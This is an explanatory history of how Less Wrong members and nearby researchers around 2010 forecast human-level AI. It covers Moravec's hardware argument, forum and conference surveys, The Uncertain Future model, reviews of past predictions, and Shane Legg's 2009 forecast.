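# AI Timelines and Computing Power in the Less Wrong Debates of 2010

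## Less Wrong in 2010 and the hardware argument

Less Wrong is a public internet forum about human rationality and artificial intelligence. Around 2010, its members and researchers at two small institutes close to it argued about when human-level AI would arrive and whether faster computers would bring it. They used "human-level AI", or artificial general intelligence (AGI), to mean roughly a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though their definitions varied. A timeline is a forecast of when such a system will arrive, ideally with probabilities spread over many years. Much of the debate about timelines returned to the hardware argument, which infers a date for human-level AI from the date at which a computer as powerful as a brain becomes cheap.

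### The forum and the people around it

Less Wrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006. Its main writers were Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes the blog's theme as getting beliefs to track reality despite overconfidence and other biases. According to *History of Less Wrong* (Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues), Yudkowsky's posts became the seed material for the new community site in February 2009, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog.

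AI was a motive for Less Wrong from the start. Yudkowsky had created SL4, a mailing list for transhumanists, around 2001, and the reasoning there frustrated him. He turned to AI safety research, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach people to reason first, hoping some of them would go on to do the research. Some of Less Wrong's early users came from SL4.

Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute (SIAI), a research charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The forum also helped the charity. According to Deku-shrub and colleagues, MIRI had enough supporters by about 2013 that Yudkowsky could stop community-building and concentrate on AI, which suggests that the forum was partly meant to recruit them.

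The other institute was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg worked and Hanson was an affiliate. Sandberg and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, wrote about what happens if software rather than hardware holds AI back. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded the company DeepMind in 2010, published his own forecasts. Many of the others wrote under usernames. Most people joined these discussions because they already thought advanced AI might matter a great deal, so they were not a representative sample of AI researchers.

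### The AI they could see

No AI system in 2010 looked close to general intelligence, though some had succeeded at narrow tasks. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Personal computers could recognise printed text and speech, with errors, and experimental vehicles had driven long distances mostly unaided. Much of the field turned towards deep learning only after a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a large margin in 2012.

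Robots lagged well behind. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied many of the numbers in the hardware argument. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) counted about ten thousand commercial mobile robots in use worldwide. The largest group carried materials around factories and warehouses, and most of those followed wires under the floor. He thought that by 2010 there might be human-sized "universal robots", with roughly the mind of a lizard, that could do almost any simple chore. By 2010 households could buy a robot vacuum cleaner, which he had also forecast, but not a universal robot.

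Moravec (1998) blamed AI's decades of slow progress on hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online summary of his book *Robot*, he plotted the power of the computers that AI researchers used and found that it stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990. Computers got much cheaper, but the money for AI shrank about as fast, and researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Then spending per machine stopped falling. Personal computers went from 10 MIPS in 1993 to over 100 in 1997, and programs began to succeed at tasks they had failed at for decades. The timing fits his explanation, but it would also fit one that combines hardware with better ideas. His own account of chess credits a handful of good ideas as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could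 examine.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, believed nearly the reverse. He thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Anyone who agreed with McCarthy had little reason to care what a brain's worth of computing would cost in 2020.

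### The argument in steps

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, later collected every published analysis of AI timelines she could find. About half of them extrapolated from hardware. The reasoning, as Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, sets it out, comes to this:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
2. Extrapolate the falling price of computing.
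3. Find the year in which brain-equivalent hardware, meaning a computer that matches the estimate from step 1, becomes cheap enough.
4. Guess how long the software will take after that, and add the delay.

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* provides the usual worked example. For step 1 he started from the retina, because people understood its function well enough to compare it with computer vision programs. Its nerve fibres carry about a million edge and motion detections at a time, refreshed about ten times a second, and Moravec reckoned that a robot vision program spends about 100 instructions on each detection:

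10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

He then scaled up from the retina to the brain by the number of neurons, a factor of about ten thousand, and arrived at 10¹³ operations per second. In steps 2 and 3 he assumed that prices would keep falling at their historical rate, so that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. This is a ten-thousandfold drop in price over about twenty years, which means the price halves roughly every eighteen months and a $1 million machine would reach the same speed in about 2015.

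Step 4 adds the forecaster's estimate of how long software will lag behind hardware. With no delay, Moravec's numbers put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, depending on how much people will pay. Ten years of programming moves that range to between 2020 and 2040. For someone who thinks the missing theory could take a century, the first three steps barely narrow the forecast.

The choice of price usually got less attention than it deserves. Moravec preferred the $1,000 machine because he thought nobody would waste a computer worth tens of millions of dollars on work any human can do when it could be solving scientific problems that nothing else can solve. In a second post on the subject, Grace (2015) replied that a machine which lasts three years and replaces a worker on about $50 an hour should be worth around $1 million, so somebody would build it over a decade before the $1,000 version.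 This seems right, since a $1,000 "brain" that works forty hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, far below the price at which employers would start buying.

A deeper problem is the assumption that human-level AI needs a fixed amount of hardware, because better software substitutes for hardware. Grace's example is the board game Go, in which a strong program, MoGo, could simulate 64 games per move and play as well as a weak program, FatMan, simulating 1,024. AI could come well before brain-equivalent hardware gets cheap if programmers are better designers than evolution was, or long after if they are worse. Grace still thought human-level AI was moderately more likely to arrive around the time of brain-equivalent hardware.

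### What Moravec was dating

Later readers dispute whether Moravec's 2010 and 2030 were dates for hardware or for AI itself. By the wording of *Mind Children*, they were dates for hardware, because the sentence that contains them is about when the computing power "required for a humanlike computer" would be on sale at each price. He also described a robot that would work alongside people, reason far better than they do, and perceive and move about as well. He placed that robot half a century ahead, which from 1988 means about 2038.

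Moravec's own accounts of his forecast in *Mind Children* differ. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) summarized it as "humanlike performance" in $10,000 personal computers in forty years, or around 2028. Six years later, he described the same forecast as ten trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. Both accounts give the same price and roughly the same period, but the second doesn't mention humanlike performance.

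Moravec's writings of the late 1990s separate the two dates a little better. In the abstract of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he predicted that cheap machines would have the required hardware in the 2020s, while the preface to *Robot* put humanlike competence in $1,000 computers forty years off, in about 2038. By 2009, as Grace quotes him, he expected robot intelligence to surpass human intelligence "well before 2050". Saying that he forecast human-level AI for 2010 is therefore a misreading. It is more defensible to say that he forecast it for some time between 2028 and 2040, because he expected capable software to follow closely behind capable machines.

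That confidence came after some disappointments. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) had argued that humanlike performance needed about a million times more computing power and that a crash programme could supply it in as little as ten years. No government or company started such a programme. His brain estimate also rose, from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in 1988 and 10¹⁴ in 1998, when he began scaling from the retina by volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger. The last increase hardly changed his predicted date, since the price of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed.

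### How much the brain estimate matters

Moravec knew that extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain was risky, and he offered chess as a check. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer, about one-thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and it played at world-champion level. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he counted the match as support, but no one had independently measured the fraction Kasparov used. Grace concludes instead that machines mastered chess well before they had brain-equivalent hardware because people can write a chess program more efficient than anything that evolved in the brain.

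Other estimates were much higher. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce the brain's functions, a thousand times Moravec's 1988 figure. He had reached about the same number in 1999 by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. At Moravec's rate of price decline, a thousand times more computing power would take fifteen years longer to reach the same price.

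The widest spread came from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular scanned brain. They did not know how detailed the model would have to be, so they estimated the computing power needed at several levels of detail and extrapolated the year in which $1 million would buy enough for each. They used two price trends, one for commodity computers and a faster one for supercomputers. The table gives the three levels that their workshop participants considered most plausible, as Grace reports them. FLOP/s means arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second.

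| What the model reproduces | FLOP/s needed | $1 million machine, commodity trend | $1 million machine, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, their connections and the timing of their signals (spiking neural network) | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within the parts of each neuron (electrophysiology) | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Concentrations of chemicals within the cells as well (metabolome) | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

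The earliest and latest dates are 68 years apart, and all of them assume that prices keep falling on trend. Each tenfold increase in the requirement adds six or seven years on the commodity trend and about three and a half on the supercomputer trend. The two trends give dates 23 years apart at the coarsest level and 43 years apart at the finest. A project with $1 billion to spend would meet the requirement roughly two decades sooner on the commodity trend and one decade sooner on the supercomputer trend.

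Moravec estimated the computation an efficient program would need to do the brain's job, while the roadmap estimated what emulating a brain would take. Its figures are therefore not corrections of his. An emulation copies the brain's machinery without anyone having to understand how it produces thought, but it needs more computation as a result. It also needs a scan of a brain and good models of neurons, and cheaper chips alone don't make either easier to get. For someone who doubts that programmers will soon work out the principles of intelligence, the emulation dates are the relevant ones. Even so, the range from 10¹³ to 10²⁵ is so wide that Grace, using 2015 prices, put the cost of a brain's worth of computing anywhere from $3 to $1 trillion an hour.

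### The 2008 debate on sudden takeoff

The participants also brought an unresolved argument about what would happen once AI systems could improve AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts on the question from late 2008; "foom" was the forum's word for a sudden rise in capability as AI improves itself. Yudkowsky expected a single system to pull far ahead of everything else "on a timescale of weeks or hours", in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson asked why anyone should believe that of an AI when they would not believe it of a company. He imagined a firm, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries, and pointed out that Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come close to trying this in the 1960s. Engelbart's team foresaw most of what was coming in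 computing but still lost its funding and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need not only a few big insights but also thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community. Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because an AI's output would improve the AI itself much faster than a better mouse improves an engineer. They also disagreed about what would come first, since Hanson expected AI to begin with emulated human brains, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The two views give computing power different roles, though neither implies a date. If one program can leap ahead in weeks, a great deal depends on how much spare hardware is available at the time (the "hardware overhang"), whereas if progress comes from thousands of small improvements in many places, cheaper computers mostly help everyone at once.

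## Surveys and a forecasting model: the dates people gave

People who disagreed about the speed of takeoff could still agree about dates. Between 2009 and 2013, forum members and the researchers around them tried several times to find out which dates they had in mind, and the answers differed by more than some of them had realised.

### The forum's own surveys

Scott Alexander, who posted as Yvain, ran the forum's first survey in the spring of 2009 and got 166 responses. He asked when the Singularity would happen, a loose name for the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. The median answer was 2067. He asked again in late 2011, when 1,090 people took part, and reported a median of 2080 in *2011 Survey Results*. A quarter of those answers fell before 2050 and a quarter after 2150.

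He relied on medians because a few people gave extremely distant years. The mean answer in 2009 was the year 9,899, which he attributed to one respondent who insisted on 100,000. One such answer among 166 would raise the mean by only about 600 years, so others almost certainly gave very distant years too.

The 2011 quartiles show how much respondents disagreed with each other. Each respondent gave one year, which they thought the Singularity was equally likely to come before or after, and a quarter of them gave a year before 2050. This doesn't mean the group gave the Singularity a 25% chance of happening by 2050. The survey had no question about how sure respondents were.

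The comment thread *2011 less wrong census survey* preserves the wording of the question. The question began "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" Respondents were to give a year that the Singularity was equally likely to fall before or after, or leave the box blank if they thought it would never happen. One respondent asked what to do if you think the Singularity is slightly less than 50% likely ever to happen, since no year would then have a 50% chance of the Singularity coming before it, but a blank would suggest far too much certainty that it never will.

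The ambiguity can move an answer by decades. Someone might give the Singularity a 60% chance of ever happening and think that, if it does happen, there is a 50% chance of it by 2060 and a five-in-six chance by 2120. Their answer is 2060 if they assume the Singularity will happen, but 2120 if they include the chance that it never does, because 60% × 5/6 = 50%. A later edition of the survey explicitly asked for the date assuming the Singularity happens.

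The rule about blanks also removed the firmest sceptics from the median and added some guesses. One respondent felt unqualified to name a year but did so to avoid being counted as a "never".

Several people suspected that the survey had biased their answers towards 2100. An earlier question had asked for the chance that humanity would reach that year without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people. People's guesses tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. One respondent read a warning about this in the comments, tried hard to think of other years, and typed 2100 anyway. Another gave a much earlier year than their past comments would have suggested.

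Alexander changed the order of the questions after the first 104 responses and compared the answers before and after with a t-test, which checks whether two groups' averages differ by more than chance would explain. He found no significant difference, and the small gap was in the opposite direction from what anchoring would produce, though I would be reluctant to call the matter settled.

A t-test compares means, and Alexander had called the mean useless because of the huge answers. Unless he removed those first, the test could easily have missed a shift of ten or twenty years. The first 104 people were also probably keener members than the rest, and keener members tended to give earlier dates, which could have hidden a pull towards 2100.

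One commenter combined forum points, reading of Yudkowsky's posts and time in the community into a single score of involvement for 822 respondents. Once the commenter had cut off the extreme answers, more involved respondents gave earlier dates. They were also more likely to give a date at all. The survey had grown more than sixfold, and only 28% of the 2011 respondents had been around since the Overcoming Bias days. The apparent move in the median from 2067 to 2080 could therefore have come from newcomers who expected later dates, even if no veterans changed their minds.

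About a third of the respondents to the 2011 survey were computer scientists, but only 43 people, or 4%, worked on AI, so this was not a poll of experts. The respondents' median age was 25.

### Why a Singularity date is not an AGI date

Kurzweil predicted the Singularity for 2045, using the word to mean a level of total computing power. He expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text tries to tell the machine from a person. Someone who agreed with him would have answered Alexander's question with 2045 while expecting something like human-level AI sixteen years earlier.

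The size of the gap depends on the speed of takeoff. If a system goes from human level to far beyond it in weeks, as Yudkowsky expected, the two dates are practically the same. If progress comes from thousands of small improvements, as Hanson expected, decades could separate them, and some people might expect human-level AI but no Singularity, in which case they would have left the box blank. The typical member's date for AGI was therefore probably somewhat earlier than 2080, though the survey doesn't show by how much.

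### What the specialists expected

Researchers who wanted to build general intelligence gave earlier dates. Baum and colleagues questioned 21 people, 17 of whom were doing AI research, at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on the subject. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median participant gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

Baum and colleagues also asked about three other milestones: passing a third-grade school test, doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and becoming superhuman. The participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the others, but disagreed about the order of the rest. Even this small, specialised group had no shared idea of what "human-level" AI would look like.

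Some participants asked which version of the Turing test the question meant. The interviewers steered them towards an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might fool a judge for five minutes. Baum and colleagues seem to have had ordinary social conversation in mind, since they said Nobel-level science might take much longer. A machine that can chat for an hour could still fall well short of human-level AI.

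The most surprising result was that participants moved their dates by only a few years when they assumed that AGI research would receive an extra $100 billion, a sum that yearly spending on AI has since passed. A typo changed the sum to $1 billion for some of them, so the result doesn't show whether the size of the budget mattered. It is still hard to reconcile with the hardware argument, since a richer project can buy the same computing power many years sooner. These researchers apparently thought, like McCarthy, that the field needed more ideas, or they doubted that anyone could spend so much money well.

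In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom asked more directly about human-level machine intelligence in a survey of participants at a Future of Humanity Institute conference on the future of machine intelligence. The blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011) gives the results, which the table lists alongside the others.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
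|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less Wrong, 2009 | 166 | Singularity | not asked | 2067 | not asked |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | AI passes a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, January 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Less Wrong, late 2011 | 1,090 | Singularity | not asked | 2080 | not asked |

Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents were much less certain about when AI would arrive than the AGI-09 group. Their 10% and 90% dates were 122 years apart, compared with 55 years for the AGI-09 group. Most of the extra uncertainty was about the later dates, since their 50% date came 22 years after their 10% date and their 90% date came a century after that.

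The dates a conference poll produces depend heavily on who attends. People go to an AGI conference because they think AGI is worth working on now, and AI Impacts thought the AGI-09 participants were likely to be unusually optimistic. The older polls in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* support this. At AI@50, a general AI conference in 2006, the median participant expected human-level AI to be more than fifty years away. Michie's 1972 survey of 67 people, mostly in AI and computer science, had a median of fifty years.

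### The Uncertain Future

Two people may both answer 2080 for different reasons. One may expect Moore's law to fail within a decade, while the other expects cheap hardware soon but thinks the software will take much longer. The Singularity Institute tried to separate such beliefs with The Uncertain Future, a web application that asked visitors about the parts of the problem and calculated a date from their answers.

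In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) described the reasoning behind the forecasting model. The best-known futurists each told one detailed story about the future, and psychologists had found that even experts put too much confidence in specific scenarios that are easy to picture. Kurzweil, for instance, gave ranges of dates without attaching probabilities to them. Visitors to the site had to enter a full probability distribution for every question, however likely the central value seemed. Separate questions covered how long Moore's law would last, how much computation a model of the brain would need, and how likely a nuclear war or another major disruption was.

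The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a fairly demanding definition of human-level AI. Such an AI can pursue complex goals in complex environments, work with other minds, take initiative, be creative and make plans, all at a human level of competence. It need not be conscious or have a sense of humour, and it could be better than people at some things and worse at others.

Programmers could create such an AI by emulating a brain or by designing a system from a theory of intelligence. The model used visitors' answers to the computing questions to estimate when the first would happen. For the second, visitors entered a distribution for the date directly, so faster computers in the model did not make a designed AI arrive sooner. Visitors who accepted Moravec's version of the hardware argument had to work out its effect on the date themselves and adjust their distribution.

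The developers listed experts' opinions next to each question, many of which a visitor could load as curves with one click. On Moore's law, Pat Gelsinger of Intel said in 2008 that the doubling would continue through 2029, while Gordon Moore said in 2005 that a fundamental limit was 10 to 20 years away.

For dates, the site used log-normal curves that count years from 1950. On such a curve, the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve, so the uncertainty is a factor to multiply or divide by rather than a number of years to add or subtract. McCarthy had said that AI might take five years or 500. The developers turned this into a curve centred on 2150, 200 years after 1950, with a standard deviation that multiplies or divides those 200 years by about 1.6. Roughly two-thirds of the probability then falls between 2076 and 2266. They put Bostrom's central date at 2050 and the cognitive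 scientist Douglas Hofstadter's at about 2098.

To combine the answers, the program used a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend only on the variables that point to it. In the continuous-time version a variable can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on the current state of the others. Suppose that AI arrives at a rate of 2% a year in normal times and 0.2% a year after a nuclear war. Without a war, the chance that AI has arrived after *t* years is

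1 − e^(−0.02*t*)

which passes 50% after about 35 years. After a war the same wait is about 350 years. The overall forecast averages over all the times at which a war might or might not happen.

### How wide inputs spread the date

An example with invented numbers shows how several uncertain quantities combine. It assumes that $1 million buys 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2010, and that this figure grows tenfold every five years until Moore's law ends and tenfold every twenty years after that. The percentages in the table are one visitor's beliefs, and each entry is the year when a $1 million machine becomes fast enough to run a brain model.

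| Moore's law ends in | Model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (25%) | Model needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (50%) | Model needs 10²⁰ FLOP/s (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (25%) | 2015 | 2040 | 2100 |
| 2035 (50%) | 2015 | 2025 | 2055 |
| 2050 (25%) | 2015 | 2025 | 2040 |

The visitor also has to guess how long it will take, once the hardware exists, to get good enough brain scans and models of neurons. For example, the visitor might guess a 25% chance of no delay, a 50% chance of a delay of ten years and a 25% chance of thirty.

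Taking the middle value every time gives 2025 plus ten years, or 2035. Each middle value has a 50% chance, so the chance of all three is one in eight. A 20% chance that a nuclear war comes first would lower that to one in ten. Without the war, and counting every other route to the same year, the probability of 2035 is still only 19%. The rest is spread from 2015 to 2130, with 28% of the total falling by 2025 and 20% after 2060. The median is 2040, five years later than the middle values give, because an early end to Moore's law adds far more time than a late end saves.

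Rayhawk and colleagues saw many users discover that they had given less than half of their own probability to the future they thought of as the main one. This is the best argument for the exercise. Someone who has worked through the table will find it hard to keep treating "2035" as a forecast.

The arithmetic treats the three inputs as independent, and so did the program, though its developers knew this was unrealistic. A brain model that has to go down to individual neurons needs both more computation and better scans than a coarse one. Treating the inputs as independent made very early and very late dates look less likely than they should have. If the low, middle and high values for computation in the example always go with the low, middle and high delays, the chance of a date after 2065 rises from 14% to 25%, and the chance of 2015 rises from 6% to 25%.

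The ready-made expert curves could also bias visitors' estimates. The developers warned that people who start from a default value usually adjust it too little, the same anchoring that worried respondents to Alexander's survey. A visitor who clicked on Gelsinger's curve before thinking about Moore's law would probably end up with an estimate close to Gelsinger's.

Breaking the problem into parts was still useful in arguments. Two people who disagreed by fifty years could compare their inputs and find that nearly all of the gap came from, say, the computation a brain model needs. The Uncertain Future was also meant as a check on intuition. If a visitor's overall guess was far from the calculated date, at least one of the two had to be wrong. The visitor had to work out which, since the overall guess might draw on something the separate questions had missed.

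### Sixty years of published predictions

Readers can also judge forecasts by how earlier ones turned out and by who made them. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed that people predict the Singularity for just before they expect to die, in time for it to save them. He named this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. One Less Wrong member found the idea disturbing, having noticed that their own date for brain emulation was only 10 or 20 years after their expected death.

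Another commenter thought Kelly's data were terrible. Kelly's list gave Bostrom's prediction as 2004, but Bostrom had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond. It gave Yudkowsky's as 2005, the low end of a range he had since disavowed. It put Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, under 2070, although he had also said "5 to 500" years. It left out several well-known people who expected AI long after their own deaths. The commenter wanted someone to email living forecasters and ask for probabilities over different periods. The forecasters were to be chosen by some standard other than having made a striking public prediction.

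People at the Singularity Institute had looked for a link with age and found that the young people they sampled didn't seem to predict later dates than the old, as Kelly's law implies they should. A member replied that this could count in favour of the law, because young people who hope for longer lives can expect to see 2050 or well beyond. A law that can be read this flexibly is hard to refute. A more useful point about selection from the same discussion was that younger people who worked on general AI, such as Legg, whose single most likely year was 2025, had chosen the field partly because they thought success was near. Researchers hurt by the collapse of AI funding in the 1980s often refused to give dates.

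Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute then searched the literature systematically and collected 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, 62 from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, used these to test Kelly's law and the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

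The predictions fit Kelly's law poorly. The forecaster's date of death could be estimated for 55 of them, and only 12 of those (22%) gave a date within five years of it. About nine would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of expected death. The forum's survey doesn't fit the law well either, since a 25-year-old in 2011 with another fifty years to live would die in about 2061, well before the median Singularity date of 2080.

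The predictions gave more support to the joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Twenty-one of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%) said AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no visible skill at predicting AI, and that anyone giving a date should be much less certain of it.

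The advice is sound, but the comparisons are weaker than they look. Journalists get many of their dates from experts, so a resemblance between the two groups may show only that they talk to each other. Failed predictions are bound to have short horizons, since one made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 42 years ahead. This partly explains why they resemble the rest. People who think AI is centuries away also have little reason to publish a date.

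Reducing each prediction to one year also loses information. If someone writes that AI will come within 100 years, the midpoint rule records a prediction of fifty years. AI Impacts later reviewed the same predictions in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, using a rule that takes the earliest year by which the forecaster claimed AI was more likely than not. This rule moves the mean from 2040 to 2067, but the median only from 2030 to 2037. Under either rule, the median is more than forty years earlier than the one in the forum's 2011 survey, though the dataset includes decades of old predictions.

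Armstrong and Sotala also made a general argument about expertise that doesn't depend on any of these counts. Experts judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI has had that feedback. They also distinguished progress by grind, meaning steady work whose pace is fairly predictable, from progress by insight. Moore's law is an extreme case of grind, because the efforts of many thousands of engineers average out. Insight is harder to predict. Nobody can say when anyone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since the nineteenth century, and with AI it isn't even clear what the missing insights are.

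Armstrong and Sotala used this distinction against the hardware argument, which they called "Moore's law hence AI". That argument works only if AI needs no new insights, and forecasters often didn't show that. They thought whole brain emulation was one of the few cases where someone had argued convincingly for grind.

### Two medians at the Singularity Institute

Even close colleagues differed this much. On 22 January 2013, *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)* (ahartell, 2013) reported that a young woman had died of brain cancer and that Alcor, an organisation that freezes people in the hope of later revival, had preserved her. The commenter James Miller brought up Kurzweil's date of 2045, since an early Singularity would improve her chances. Shulman objected, citing a study of past AI predictions, the stalled speed of single processors and the failure of several of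 Moravec's hardware-based forecasts.

When asked, Shulman put his median date for loosely human-level AI near the end of the century, assuming no catastrophe stopped progress first. He was estimating when it would become technically possible to build AI that can do almost anything a human can. He said the estimate wasn't very stable and that he would change it a lot after hearing from people with good track records in forecasting technology.

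Yudkowsky was astonished. If he believed that, he wrote, he would be hugely relieved and would spend nearly all his time on an organisation that taught people to reason. He might still work on AI safety, but mainly to help his successors. "I'd expect bloody uploads before 2100," he wrote, referring to emulated brains.

Shulman replied first that AI's progress over sixty years reflected steadily cheaper computing as well as better software. He expected hardware progress to slow dramatically during the century. He saw no sign that big innovations were arriving faster than before in games, speech, vision or navigation. Extending the trends suggested that machines would take decades to match people even on many tasks well short of general intelligence. He did not think emulation made the earlier dates plausible, because it needed a great deal of hardware and much better models of the brain.

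Yudkowsky answered by listing what he would have to believe if AI arrived only in 2120 without any great disaster. Moore's law would have to stop almost completely within 10 to 20 years of 2013. Academic AI would have to stagnate, which he found easy to believe, and so would the machine learning that stock traders used. Sandberg would have to be "wrong about basically everything to do with uploading".

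Shulman agreed that Moore's law might fail in that period, when chip features were due to reach the size of atoms. Shrinking them had been essential to the trend from the start, though the trend could continue by other means. On uploading, he noted that Sandberg had run a simulation like the one The Uncertain Future offered, with uncertain inputs and a wide spread of results centred around 2075. Sandberg also had serious doubts about whether neuroscience would supply the brain models.

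The two positions were closer than Yudkowsky's surprise suggests. If Sandberg's simulation was about right, emulations were more likely than not before 2100, and Shulman could accept that while keeping his median late in the century. The two men differed more over what steady hardware growth implied. Yudkowsky thought that if the century passed without AI, the growth must have stopped early. Shulman thought growth would probably slow, and he also took sixty years of growth without human-level AI as evidence that the remaining progress would take a long time.

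Kaj Sotala, who had drawn pessimistic conclusions about forecasting the year before, suspected that AGI might come before 2100 through brain implants. Implants had already replaced some functions of the hippocampus and cerebellum in rats. If they became routine, they could record nearby brain activity, and researchers could use the recordings to learn how the rest of the brain works.

Another participant, JoshuaFox, was puzzled that the question was still open, because he had assumed that the institute's core researchers had long ago compared notes and settled on a shared distribution. Yudkowsky said that he had first heard Shulman's figure recently, when he asked him for it in person and Shulman averaged his last several predictions to get 2083. Shulman remembered discussing dates like this with colleagues the year before.

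## Shane Legg's forecast of December 2009

Shulman's 2083 was more than half a century later than the date Shane Legg had been giving since about 2000. At the end of 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher in theoretical neuroscience at University College London, working under Peter Dayan. He had moved into neuroscience from AI. According to a profile in TIME, he was a software engineer when he first made the forecast, took it seriously enough to go back to university, and started a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003. He met Demis Hassabis at University College, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

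Legg (2009) posted the annual review of his predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, on his blog on 7 December. He discussed computers first, then algorithms, and ended with his dates.

### Supercomputers and graphics cards

Legg began with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years, measured by LINPACK, a benchmark that times a computer as it solves a large set of linear equations. The first two points after 2010 were for machines already partly built, including one of 20 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) that IBM was due to deliver in "a year and a bit". Legg also put a machine of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (an exaflop) in 2019, marked in grey because he was less sure of it.

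From this Legg predicted about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020. He also thought supercomputers were heading for 10²⁰ FLOP/s before 2030, even if growth slowed a bit after 2020. Going from 20 petaflops in early 2011 to an exaflop in 2019 is a fiftyfold increase in eight years, which requires doubling about every 17 months. Another hundredfold increase by 2030 requires doubling about every 20 months, so he allowed for only a slight slowdown. People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that the growth couldn't last another decade, and he enjoyed pointing out that they were wrong both times.

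Desktop computers were also getting faster. A PC with two high-end graphics cards could multiply matrices at around 10¹³ FLOP/s, Moravec's 1988 estimate for a whole brain. Legg had also read that weaker versions of the same cards trained large neural networks about a hundred times faster than ordinary processors.

He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. This resembles McCarthy's position, but Legg thought faster computers would still help in two ways. Researchers could test more ideas, and the algorithm they found could be less efficient and still run. On this view, cheap computing doesn't produce AGI by itself, but it makes finding a workable algorithm easier every year.

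The commenter Aron doubted that hardware was on the right path, since the brain runs on about 30 watts. Legg answered that the energy a processor uses rises with the square of its clock speed. At a tenth of the speed, each core uses a hundredth of the energy, so a hundred slow cores use as much energy as one fast core and do ten times the work. This only helps with problems that can be split into many small pieces. Neurons fire hundreds of times a second, while processors run through billions of cycles. Legg thought graphics cards were becoming more like the brain, though they were still many orders of magnitude away.

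### Why he expected the algorithms

A year among neuroscientists had persuaded Legg that the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". Part of it learns to perceive and act at several levels of detail. A reinforcement learning system beneath that part learns from rewards which actions are worth taking.

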